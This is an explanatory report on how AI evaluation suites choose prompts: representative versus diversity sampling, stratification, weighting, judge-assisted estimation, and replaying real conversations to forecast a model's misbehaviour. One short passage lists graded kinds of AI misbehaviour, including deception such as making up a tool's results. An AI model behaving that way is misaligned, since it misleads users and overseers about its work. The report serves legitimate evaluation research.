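# Diversity sampling and representative sampling in AI evaluation suites

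## What an evaluation suite samples, and what it is for

An evaluation suite is a finite set of prompts that testers give an AI model to measure how well, or how safely, it responds. A person, a program or another model grades each response, and the grades are usually averaged into one score. When many groups use the same suite, it becomes a benchmark. Testers can't cover everything people might type into a language model, so they have to choose prompts, and there are two main ways to do so. Representative sampling means choosing prompts so that their mix, after any weighting, matches a stated population, often the requests the model receives in use. Diversity sampling means choosing prompts that differ from one another, regardless of how often they occur. The same model can score quite differently on the two resulting suites, and both scores can be correct.

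### A score needs a population

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treat the items in any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set that its makers could have used. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) puts the idea formally. Let $P$ be a probability distribution over test cases $Z$, and let $\phi(f,Z)$ be the grade that model $f$ receives on case $Z$. With a single grading criterion, the model's population score is

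$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim P}[\phi(f,Z)],$$

which is the average grade over all cases, each counted as often as it turns up under $P$. The subscript is the important part. A model has no score as such, only a score on $P$, and a suite's average estimates that score only if the prompts came from $P$ or the tester corrects for the difference.

A plain average counts every prompt equally, which is appropriate only if the prompts already have the right mix. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* with an invented benchmark of twelve prompts, of which seven are mathematics and the rest are code and text generation. The model that is best at mathematics wins on the plain average, but a different model wins once the weights offset the surplus of mathematics. On real benchmarks, with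 models that are now old, their alternative weightings moved some models by as many as five places in the ranking.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics*, give a case where the population is missing altogether. They examined a test pool for software that detects expressions of grievance in online text. Half of its 2,000 sentences scored high on a word list and half scored low. Human annotators found signs of grievance in 457 of the 1,000 high scorers and 228 of the 1,000 low scorers, which makes 34 percent overall. But the even split was the curators' choice. Nine low scorers for every high scorer would have given about 25 percent from the same labels. A pooled score over an arbitrary mixture, they write, "estimates no well-defined quantity". To learn how common grievance is, they drew a fresh sample uniformly at random from a fixed population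 of sentences, and the answer was 12.9 percent. (Annotators of the new sample worked under a different protocol, so not all of the gap comes from sampling.)

### How often, whether at all, and which model

Testers use evaluation suites to find out how often a model will fail in use, whether a certain kind of failure exists at all, and which of several models is better. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, observe that developers commonly expect one set of evaluations both to stress-test the model in very unlikely situations and to help show how often it will misbehave. A small invented example shows why these two goals conflict.

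Suppose a developer has a complete log of the one million requests sent to a model. These requests are the prompt pool, the full set of candidates for the suite. The log also gives the deployment distribution, which is how often each kind of prompt reaches the model in use. One hundred of the requests describe a medical emergency in slang. The model fails on half of those and on 2 percent of the rest, so its true failure rate is 2.005 percent.

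If a tester draws 1,000 of the requests at random, each request has an inclusion probability (its chance of entering the sample) of one in a thousand. The estimated failure rate will be close to 2 percent, with a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes. But there is about a 90 percent chance that the sample contains none of the hundred emergencies, in which case the tester will probably never learn that the model is dangerous to people in an emergency.

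Now suppose the tester takes all 100 emergencies and a random 900 of the other requests. This suite contains about 50 emergency failures, but its raw failure rate is 6.8 percent, more than three times the true rate. To correct this, the tester weights each result by one divided by the prompt's inclusion probability. Each emergency was certain to be included, so its weight is 1. Each ordinary request had about a 1 in 1,111 chance of being included, so it counts as about 1,111 requests. The weighted average is 2.0 percent, the true rate.

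The repair works only because the tester knows the inclusion probabilities and none of them is zero. Someone who writes prompts by hand, or picks whatever looks difficult, has no such probabilities. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) argues that an audit of hard cases can reveal an automatic grader's failures but, without a justified sampling model and weights, cannot estimate the grader's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) in the target population. Suppose, for example, that a grader catches 90 percent of bad responses and wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones. About 95 percent of its flags are correct if half the responses in the audit are bad, but only about 15 percent are correct in traffic where one response in a hundred is bad.

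A random sample represents only the pool it comes from, so it matters which population that pool represents. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses a pool of 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks. A random sample from that pool would represent the 35 benchmarks, not any group of users. A sample that represents one group of users also may not represent another. Social scientists call this the problem of external validity, and *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies it to evaluations in which the system outputs or human raters in the laboratory differ from those in deployment.

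### Coverage, and what it does to an average

When a suite is used to find out whether a failure exists, its natural measure is coverage, the share of relevant kinds of case that have at least one prompt. Some writers also call a suite with good coverage "representative". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, trace this ambiguity back to surveys of the term that the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published in 1979 and 1980. A representative sample can be a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion, or a Noah's Ark, with something from every group regardless of proportion. This report defines representative sampling in the first sense. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard note that a sample built strictly for coverage will most likely not match the population's distribution, so averages taken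 from it will differ too.

Coverage requires a list of the kinds of prompt to cover. When no such list exists, researchers often use embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings. A program can then select prompts spread across this space without anyone having to name its regions.

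Ailem and colleagues show that such spreading can distort scores. They built up benchmarks one prompt at a time, either at random or by always adding the prompt farthest on average from those already chosen. On ANLI, a test of logical inference with 1,200 prompts, scores on the randomly selected prompts tracked those on the full benchmark. With farthest-first selection, every model scored around 50 percent on the first 400 prompts, so the subset gave the wrong scores and hardly distinguished the models. Results were similar on two multiple-choice benchmarks but not on a news-summarization one.

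### Comparing rankings

Comparing models is in one respect easier than measuring their absolute performance. If a suite is too hard by the same amount for every model, all the scores are wrong but the ranking is still right. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which systematically reworded benchmark questions, similarly reports that benchmarks overstate absolute performance but may be reasonable for comparing models. But when models have different strengths, as in the twelve-prompt example, the ranking depends on the mix of prompts.

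To judge whether a small suite preserves the full pool's ranking, researchers usually measure the agreement between the two rankings with Spearman's or Kendall's rank correlation. Suppose the full pool ranks four models A, B, C, D, and two small suites rank them as follows.

| Model | Full pool | Suite X | Suite Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3 |

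Spearman's coefficient works from the difference $d_i$ between each model's two ranks. With $n$ models and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

For suite X, every difference is 1, so the squares add up to 4 and $\rho = 1 - 24/60 = 0.6$. For suite Y, the squares are 0, 4, 1 and 1, which gives $\rho = 1 - 36/60 = 0.4$.

Kendall's coefficient works from pairs of models. A pair is concordant if both rankings put it in the same order and discordant if they do not, and

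$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Four models make six pairs. Suite X reverses A–B and C–D, and suite Y reverses B–C and B–D, so $\tau = (4-2)/6 \approx 0.33$ for both. Both coefficients run from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly opposite orders. They differ here because Spearman's squares the distance each model moves in rank, which gives more weight to model B's large drop in suite Y.

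Suite X ranks the wrong model first but has the higher Spearman correlation. Neither coefficient penalizes a swap at the top more than one at the bottom, or accounts for how far apart the scores were. A high rank correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for someone who only wants to know which model to buy.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the test items the same and changed only the wording of the grading model's instructions. On one question-answering task, the rankings under different wordings agreed only weakly ($\tau$ = 0.18), and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third.

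### Two meanings of "diversity"

"Diversity" is at least as ambiguous a word as "representative". Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as more diverse, and found that only 52.9 percent explicitly justified the need for diverse data. The makers used the word for many kinds of variety, including variety in weather and in verbs. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that papers do not always make clear which definition they use.

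Two meanings of "diverse" cause most of the confusion in the literature on evaluation suites. In the first, a suite is diverse if its prompts differ from one another in content. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) uses the word this way and treats two prompts as redundant when their embeddings are close enough.

The other is about results. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, call a benchmark diverse to the degree that its tasks disagree about the ranking of models. "Task disagreement" is a clearer name for this. They measure it with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, $W$, which extends the idea of rank agreement to more than two rankings. Ordinarily a $W$ of 1 means that all the rankings are identical. Zhang and Hardt subtract it from 1, so that in their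 paper 0 means identical rankings and 1 means rankings that look random. A benchmark that consists of one task copied many times scores 0. (Their $\tau$ is unusual as well. It is the share of discordant pairs, so there too a low number means agreement. In the four-model example both versions happen to equal one third.)

A suite can have diverse content but little task disagreement. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analyzed the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks that range from general knowledge and school mathematics to writing code, and found that a single component accounted for 90 percent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor behind 75 percent of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 models. Tests with very different content therefore largely rank models in similar orders. Some of this agreement probably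 comes from the choice of models, since almost any tests will give similar rankings for a group that ranges from very weak to very strong. However, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding benchmark and a hard knowledge benchmark, though this may be based on very few models.

Prompts with nearly the same content can also produce different results. *State of What Art?* (2024) compared models under many paraphrases of the same instructions. For the vast majority of tasks, the top three models under the original wording differed from the top three by average or best performance across the paraphrases. Ailem and colleagues tested whether prompts with similar embeddings also produced similar patterns of success and failure across models. Of their four benchmarks, only the summarization one showed a significant relationship between the prompts themselves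 and the results. On ANLI, the relationship appeared only when they compared the human-written explanations of why a model had gone wrong. Control analyses in the proximity-graph paper similarly found that closeness of embeddings reflected category and difficulty but did not make prompts interchangeable. Spreading prompts out by embedding does vary their subject matter, but whether it also varies the ways in which models fail is a separate empirical question.

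### How benchmark makers choose their prompts

Most published benchmarks fit neither ideal very well. For the review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts coded papers published up to 2024 at six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, recording how each benchmark's makers had selected its items. Many benchmarks used more than one method, so the shares for each method add up to more than 100 percent.

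| Method | What it involves | Used at all | Used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Defining a space of tasks and picking items from it strategically | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | Keeping the items in a larger set that satisfy stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | Taking datasets that are readily available | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random | Defining a space of tasks and drawing items from it at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

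Random sampling is the rarest of the four methods and the only one with known inclusion probabilities. Reuse of old material is common, with 42.6 percent of the benchmarks taking items from existing benchmarks and 38.2 percent drawing on human exams and other pre-existing sources. To illustrate the problem with reuse, the reviewers cite AIME, an American mathematics competition taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on them would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle.

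The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because agreement between two reviewers coding the same paper was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect) and the review leaves out suites that AI companies release without formal peer review. The gap between 17 and 55 percent is probably too wide for these limitations to matter.

Even the random samples represent only the tasks that the makers chose to define, such as informal passages from a database of scientific papers. Those tasks may not resemble what users ask for, and fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to describe and justify how they selected a benchmark's problems, and to discuss how a convenience sample limits the generality of their conclusions. That would help readers, but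 it would not give testers a population to sample from. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) says it is impossible to demonstrate that a sample is representative if nobody knows the distribution of the population. This is slightly too strong, because a tester who has a complete record of use can draw from it at random, and the sample will match the record on average, whatever its distribution.

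## Random and stratified samples

The simplest way to make a small suite stand for a large pool is to draw prompts at random, with the same chance of selection for each. Suppose a tester draws $n$ prompts from a pool of $N$ and records $y_i = 1$ if the model fails on prompt $i$ and $y_i = 0$ if it doesn't. The sample mean $\bar y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i$ estimates the pool's failure rate, and its standard error is

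$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar y)=\sqrt{\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{S^2}{n}},$$

where $S^2$ is the variance of the grades across the pool. With pass-or-fail grades and a failure rate of $p$, $S^2$ is very nearly $p(1-p)$. At a failure rate of 3 percent, 400 prompts give a standard error of 0.85 percentage points, whether the pool holds a hundred thousand requests or a hundred million. Halving that error takes 1,600 prompts.

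Part of the error in a random sample comes from chance differences in the mix of topics. If 30 percent of the pool is coding questions, one sample of 400 may include 110 of them and the next 130. A tester who already knows which questions are about coding can remove this source of error.

### Dividing the pool before drawing from it

In stratified sampling, the tester first divides the pool into strata, which are groups that don't overlap and together contain every prompt, and then draws a separate random sample from each. Let stratum $h$ hold $N_h$ prompts, a share $W_h = N_h/N$ of the pool, and let $\bar y_h$ be the mean grade of the $n_h$ prompts drawn from it. The stratified estimate and its variance are

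$$\hat\mu_{\text{st}}=\sum_h W_h\,\bar y_h, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_{\text{st}})=\sum_h W_h^2\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{S_h^2}{n_h}.$$

The only variance in the formula is $S_h^2$, the variance within each stratum. Differences between strata add no error because the tester fixes each stratum's share of the sample in advance. Useful strata therefore separate the prompts a model handles well from those it handles badly. If the failure rate is the same in every stratum, dividing the pool does not reduce the error.

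The theory comes from surveys of people. In 1926 the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to choose which of the 1921 census records to keep. They picked 29 of the country's 214 districts that together would resemble Italy as a whole. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, examined the assumptions behind this kind of purposive selection, which many statisticians then considered as good as random sampling. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field, Neyman demonstrated that stratified random sampling was preferable to purposive balancing as then practiced. More than half of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used targeted selection, which is closer to Gini and Galvani's method than to Neyman's.

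### How many prompts to draw from each stratum

Under proportional allocation, each stratum's share of the sample equals its share of the pool, so $n_h = nW_h$. Every prompt then has the same inclusion probability and the plain average needs no weights. Under equal allocation, each of $H$ strata gets $n/H$ prompts, whatever its size. Neyman allocation takes more prompts from strata that are large or variable:

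$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_hS_h}{\sum_j W_jS_j}.$$

The English statistician Arthur Bowley had worked out the proportional version in 1926, and Neyman dropped Bowley's condition that every unit have an equal chance of selection. (Alexander Tschuprow had derived the same formula in 1923, but statisticians found that paper only after Neyman's appeared.)

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives both proportional and Neyman allocation by minimizing $\sum_h a_h/n_h$ when the $n_h$ must add up to $n$. At the minimum, an extra prompt reduces the sum by the same amount in every stratum, so $a_h/n_h^2$ is constant and $n_h$ is proportional to $\sqrt{a_h}$. For the smallest variance, $a_h = W_h^2S_h^2$, which gives Neyman allocation. For the tightest guarantee that holds however variable the grades turn out to be, $a_h = W_h^2$, which gives proportional allocation. Proportional allocation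 is therefore a reasonable default when the $S_h$ are unknown, and Neyman allocation can beat it only with information that usually takes effort to get.

*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) gives the version of the formula for strata with different grading costs. If grading one answer in stratum $h$ costs $c_h$, then $n_h$ becomes proportional to $W_hS_h/\sqrt{c_h}$. If a medical answer costs four times as much to grade as an everyday one, the tester should grade half as many medical answers, relative to everyday ones, as the basic formula recommends.

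### Dividing by the inclusion probability

Any allocation other than the proportional one calls for weights like those in the medical-emergency example. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general method in 1952, a year after R. D. Narain had proposed the same estimator. If prompt $i$ has inclusion probability $\pi_i$ and $s$ is the set of prompts drawn, then

$$\hat\mu_{\text{HT}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in s}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

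The formula works because each prompt in the pool enters the sample with probability $\pi_i$ and adds $y_i/\pi_i$ to the sum when it does, so on average it contributes exactly $y_i$. These average contributions add up to the pool's total. In a stratified sample $\pi_i = n_h/N_h$, and the formula reduces to $\sum_h W_h\bar y_h$. Importance sampling applies the same division when each prompt has its own probability.

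Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, set out the proof for language-model evaluation that the stratified estimate, averaged over repeated samples, equals the pool's true average. The proof holds for any division into strata and any fixed allocation with at least one prompt in each. Badly drawn strata or poor quotas therefore reduce precision but do not bias the estimate.

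### Four kinds of request and two models

An invented example shows how much the allocation matters. Suppose a chatbot's traffic has four strata, and two models fail on them at these rates.

| Kind of request | Share of traffic | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Coding | 30% | 4% | 5% |
| Health and legal advice | 9.9% | 5% | 5% |
| Disclosures of self-harm | 0.1% | 40% | 5% |

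Weighting each failure rate by its share of traffic gives true overall rates of 2.94 percent for A and 4.40 percent for B, so A fails less often in use. If a tester instead writes a suite with 100 prompts of each kind and takes the plain average, the expected failure rates are 12.75 percent for A and 4.75 percent for B. The ranking reverses because disclosures of self-harm make up a quarter of the suite but only a thousandth of the traffic.

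Weighting each group's result by its share of traffic gives 2.94 and 4.40 again. The allocations of 400 prompts differ less in precision than one might expect. The numbers below are for model A, and the last column is the standard error of its overall failure rate in percentage points.

| Allocation | Everyday | Coding | Health and legal | Self-harm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 240 | 120 | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.84 |
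| Neyman | 204 | 143 | 52 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Equal, with weights | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.05 |

A simple random sample of 400 also has a standard error of 0.84, to two decimals. Stratifying hardly helps here because the three groups that make up nearly all the traffic fail at similar rates. The equal sample estimates the overall rate about as precisely as a proportional sample of 257 would, so the tester in effect loses 143 prompts.

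In return, the tester learns about the smallest group. With 100 disclosures, A's estimated failure rate on them is 40 percent, with a standard error of 4.9 points, and B's is 5 percent, with a standard error of 2.2 points. That gap is too large to be explained by chance. A proportional sample of 400 contains 0.4 disclosures on average, so most such samples contain none. A tester using simple random sampling would need about 100,000 prompts to collect 100 disclosures.

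Neyman allocation does little better. Grades vary most in the self-harm group, but its share of traffic is so small that it still gets only one prompt. Morikawa and colleagues warn that a design that makes one average as precise as possible can neglect small groups that matter for safety, and they recommend a minimum quota for each stratum. In the example, if the tester reserves 50 prompts for disclosures and divides the other 350 in proportion, A's overall standard error rises only from 0.84 to 0.89, and the standard error of its failure rate on disclosures is 6.9 points.

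None of these samples settles which model is better overall. The true gap is 1.47 points. If the two models' errors were independent, a proportional sample of 400 would put the wrong model ahead about 13 percent of the time, and the weighted equal sample about 20 percent. Many of the same prompts are usually hard for both models, so giving both the same prompts should cancel some of the sampling error. Still, 400 prompts can easily show that A is dangerous to people who disclose self-harm without showing that it is better at everything else.

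### How much stratification saves

In real evaluations, the gain from stratifying depends on whether the tester can predict where a model will fail. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, formed strata from predictions of a model's accuracy on computer-vision datasets. At best, this was ten times as efficient as simple random sampling. The gains for language models in 2026 are mostly much smaller.

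Liu, Liu and colleagues had a small model answer every question ten times and sorted the questions into five strata by how much its answers disagreed in meaning. They used these strata to estimate a larger model's score. On MMLU-Redux, a set of 3,000 questions from 57 academic subjects, they used mean squared error, the average squared gap between the estimate and the true score, to compare several ways of dividing the sample among the strata.

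| Allocation across the five strata | Squared error relative to a simple random sample |
|---|---|
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Approximate Neyman, using the small model's consistency | 83.7% |
| Exact Neyman, using the true variances | 82.8% |

A squared error 83.7 percent as large corresponds to a typical error about 8.5 percent smaller. The approximate Neyman version matched the accuracy of a simple random sample with 15 to 28 percent fewer labels, depending on the benchmark. The approximation was deliberately mild, with a constant in its formula that prevents the sampling rate in one stratum from exceeding that in another by more than a factor of about 1.7. Five strata worked better than two, which separated easy from hard questions poorly, or eight, which left too few prompts in each.

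A tester without a small model to estimate the variances can use a pilot sample instead, but this is risky. Suppose a model fails 2 percent of the time in some stratum and the pilot has five prompts there. The pilot has a 90 percent chance of containing no failures, which makes the estimated variance zero, and a tester who trusts the estimate will stop sampling that stratum. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Yong Cai and Ahnaf Rafi showing that Neyman allocation with estimated variances can do worse than a balanced sample when the pilot is small.

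Morikawa and colleagues compared ways of allocating labels when estimating a classifier's error rate on online comments. They divided the comments into five strata of equal size by the classifier's confidence, so equal and proportional allocation were the same. The squared error under that allocation was at most 21 percent above that of the ideal allocation. A rule that always took the next label from the stratum with the largest estimated benefit had up to 33.6 times the ideal squared error. It assigned 1,506 of 2,000 labels to the least confident stratum, where the ideal number was 703. Their own method replaces each estimated variance with a random draw from the values that are plausible given the data, so a stratum with a misleading pilot sample can still receive more labels. Its squared error stayed within about 8 percent of the ideal. Without such a method, a tester risks much larger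 errors by trying to match the ideal allocation than by using proportional allocation.

### Using automatic scores twice

Many evaluations now have a cheap automatic score for every response, usually from another language model acting as a judge, and human labels for only a few. The scores can help in two ways. Before labeling, the tester can use them to form strata. After labeling, the tester can use them to correct the estimate:

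$$\hat\mu_b=\sum_h W_h\left\{\bar y_h+b_h\left(\bar s_h^{\,\text{pool}}-\bar s_h^{\,\text{sample}}\right)\right\},$$

where $\bar s_h$ is the average automatic score in the whole stratum or in its sample. If the sampled responses happen to have unusually high scores, a positive $b_h$ moves the human average down.

Papers often report the combined benefit of the two steps. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) separated their effects in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* by replaying evaluations that already had complete human labels. They used three datasets of human preferences between responses, plus 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. They hid the labels, revealed the quarter that each method selected, and compared the method's estimate with the result from all the labels.

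Most of the benefit came from sampling. On the preference data, leaving out the score strata raised squared error by between 7 and 62 percent, and for one question-answering system it nearly tripled the error. Randomly shuffling the scores removed the advantage of stratifying, which confirms that the advantage came from the information in the scores. With ten score strata per group, the best possible fixed linear correction reduced squared error by only a further 1.00 to 5.27 percent. Without score strata, corrections fitted to the labels had reduced it by 5 to 38 percent. Stratification and correction largely use the same information, so a correction that helps a lot with a simple random sample may add almost nothing to a stratified one.

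Unequal quotas gave much less predictable results. When Liu, Zou and colleagues set them from the judge's own uncertainty, the change in squared error ranged from a 49.5 percent fall for one question-answering system to a 71.7 percent rise for another. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain that the answers in the top stratum had support, so that stratum's quota was reduced from 25 labels to 5, but people agreed with the judge only 77 percent of the time. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata, then taking the ordinary stratified mean.

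Two other papers help explain when more elaborate designs are useful. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, show that when a tester already corrects for the judge, good strata group responses on which the judge makes similar errors, even if the responses differ in quality. Their version of Neyman allocation assigns more human labels to the strata where those errors vary most. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human reviews can be saved by sampling two strata at different rates when the judge is more reliable in one than the other. If the judge explains 80 percent of the variance in human ratings in one stratum and 10 percent in the other, this saves up to 12.9 percent of the reviews. With 60 and 30 percent, it saves barely 2 percent.

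Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, report a larger gain. They grouped items into strata by the judge's confidence, estimated how often the judge missed failures and raised false alarms in each stratum, and then averaged the strata's failure rates, weighted by each stratum's share. Squared error was up to roughly 30 percent lower than with the strongest alternative, and the gains were largest when labels were few. But this compares whole procedures, so it doesn't isolate what the sampling contributed.

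#### Better estimates can give worse rankings

A more precise score for each system doesn't guarantee a better choice between them. In the question-answering experiment, the uncertainty-based quotas lowered squared error for 13 of the 19 systems. Yet with 250 labels per system, they identified the truly best one in 97.21 percent of replays, against 99.07 percent for proportional quotas. The error that matters for a comparison is

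$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_A-\hat\mu_B)=\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_A)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu_A,\hat\mu_B).$$

The covariance term is large when two systems answer the same questions and get the same ones wrong. Quotas tailored to each system leave them with fewer questions in common, which lowers the covariance. That drop accounted for about 80 percent of the increase in error across all pairs of systems, although for the winner and its two closest rivals most of the increase came from less precise individual scores.

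*ReLE* (2026) describes a benchmark already in use for Chinese language models, which grades 5 percent of each stratum as a pilot and then applies Neyman allocation separately for each model. This saves computation, but models with different quotas will share fewer prompts, so comparisons between them may be less reliable. The ideal quotas also differ in the four-group example, with 204 everyday questions for model A and 230 for model B. For a leaderboard, using the same sample for every model is probably worth a slightly larger error in each score.

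### Writing prompts to fill the strata

All of these methods need a pool to draw from. When none exists, a tester can generate prompts for each stratum instead. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, describe a system that does this from a description of the task. The user chooses attributes such as topic, difficulty, input length and type of reasoning, and every combination of their values becomes a stratum. With a budget of $N$ prompts and $|\mathcal S|$ strata, the system generates at least

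$$n_s \ge \left\lfloor \frac{N}{|\mathcal S|}\right\rfloor$$

prompts for each stratum and distributes the remainder to balance the individual attributes. It also reports the number of prompts actually produced in every stratum, so that the user can check the coverage. The stated purpose is to include edge cases and minority groups that a random sample would mostly leave out.

The guaranteed minimum number of prompts per stratum depends on the size of the suite. Four attributes with three values each make 81 strata. Apartsin and Aperstein's case studies on drug interactions, clinical text and law used 40 prompts each, and a suite of that size with 81 strata would have a guaranteed minimum of zero. A user who wants to cover every stratum needs either few attributes or many prompts.

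Attribute-stratified generation is a form of equal allocation, so a plain average over the suite ignores each group's share of use, as the 12.75 and 4.75 percent in the four-group example did. *CoEval* offers optional weights, but they give more weight to questions that separate the candidate models, which helps rank the models but doesn't bring the score closer to the mix in use. A user who knows the traffic shares could weight by those instead. Even then, the estimate would assume that the generating model writes disclosures of self-harm, for example, the way people in distress write them, an assumption that a random sample of real disclosures avoids.

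### Where strata fail

If a tester uses stratum shares $\tilde W_h$ when the true ones are $W_h$, and $\mu_h$ is the failure rate in stratum $h$, the estimate is off by $\sum_h(\tilde W_h-W_h)\mu_h$ on average. This error doesn't shrink as the sample grows, and the standard error doesn't reflect it. In the four-group example, B would become the better model overall only if disclosures of self-harm rose from 0.1 to about 4.1 percent of traffic and everyday questions fell by the same amount. That is unlikely for a general chatbot but quite possible for a counseling service that adopts the same model because of its published average.

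Misplaced stratum boundaries can distort the estimate for one stratum without biasing the overall estimate. Suppose a classifier sorts requests into strata and recognizes only 60 percent of self-harm disclosures, leaving the less direct ones among the everyday questions. The overall estimate is still right on average, because every request belongs to some stratum and has a chance of selection. But the figure for "disclosures of self-harm" covers only those the classifier recognizes, which may well be the ones the model handles best.

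One stratum in the grievance data that Tian and Rizoiu examined had a misleading name. The curators labeled half of the sentences "random", but all of these scored below 0.05 on the word list, while all sentences in the other half scored at least 0.30. Sentences with scores in between could not be selected, so weighting the two halves by their true shares would still not have represented the whole population. The split also guaranteed that the word list could do no better than chance within the "random" half, even though some of those sentences expressed grievance.

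Finally, a tester can't set a quota for a group that nobody has thought of. An extra stratum for prompts that fit no category helps a little, since a random draw from it may include unforeseen kinds of request. But if such a kind is as rare as the disclosures in the example, a few hundred prompts will probably not include it, and the tester won't be able to tell from the results that it is missing.

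## Sampling prompts from real usage

The best source of prompts for estimating how a model will behave in use is a record of what people have already asked. Drawing from that record at random is the simplest form of usage-weighted sampling, and it doesn't require anyone to define strata or guess their shares. But developers usually want the estimate before release, when the only record is of conversations with an older model.

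Williams and colleagues avoid this problem by replaying old conversations with the new model, a method they call deployment simulation. Their study is especially useful because they later counted the failures in real traffic and published both their accurate and inaccurate forecasts.

### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps.

1. The developer draws user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discards the rest.
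2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that the developer isn't yet tracking.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes a grading prompt for each kind, and counts how often each one occurs. These frequencies are the forecast.
5. If the model is released, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with it and compares the results.

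Let $D_Y$ be the distribution of prefixes from conversations with the old model $Y$. The forecast rate of misbehavior $c$ for the new model $X$ is

$$r_c(X\to Y)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim D_Y}\left[\Pr(\text{reply of } X \text{ to } h \text{ shows } c)\right].$$

The developer estimates this with a plain average over the sampled messages. The true rate after release is a similar average over $D_X$, the conversations people have with $X$ itself, using replies from the real product. The forecast will be good if people keep asking for similar things and the simulated environment is close enough to the real one.

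The method simulates only one reply per conversation. It doesn't show how the user would have reacted, and any replies in the prefix still come from the old model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The method also samples messages rather than people, so someone who sends 200 messages a week counts 200 times as much as someone who sends one.

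### Which conversations counted

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Another copy of GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or encouragement of delusions, and most of the other nine involved deception, such as making up a tool's results.

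Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats and traffic from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They also dropped conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process. They say their rates best represent this filtered traffic.

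Some of these exclusions probably matter. People presumably use Temporary Chats for things they would rather not have on record, and a company's customer-service bot gets very different requests than ChatGPT does. These conversations have an inclusion probability of zero, so weighting cannot make up for their absence.

### Prompts that had caused failures before

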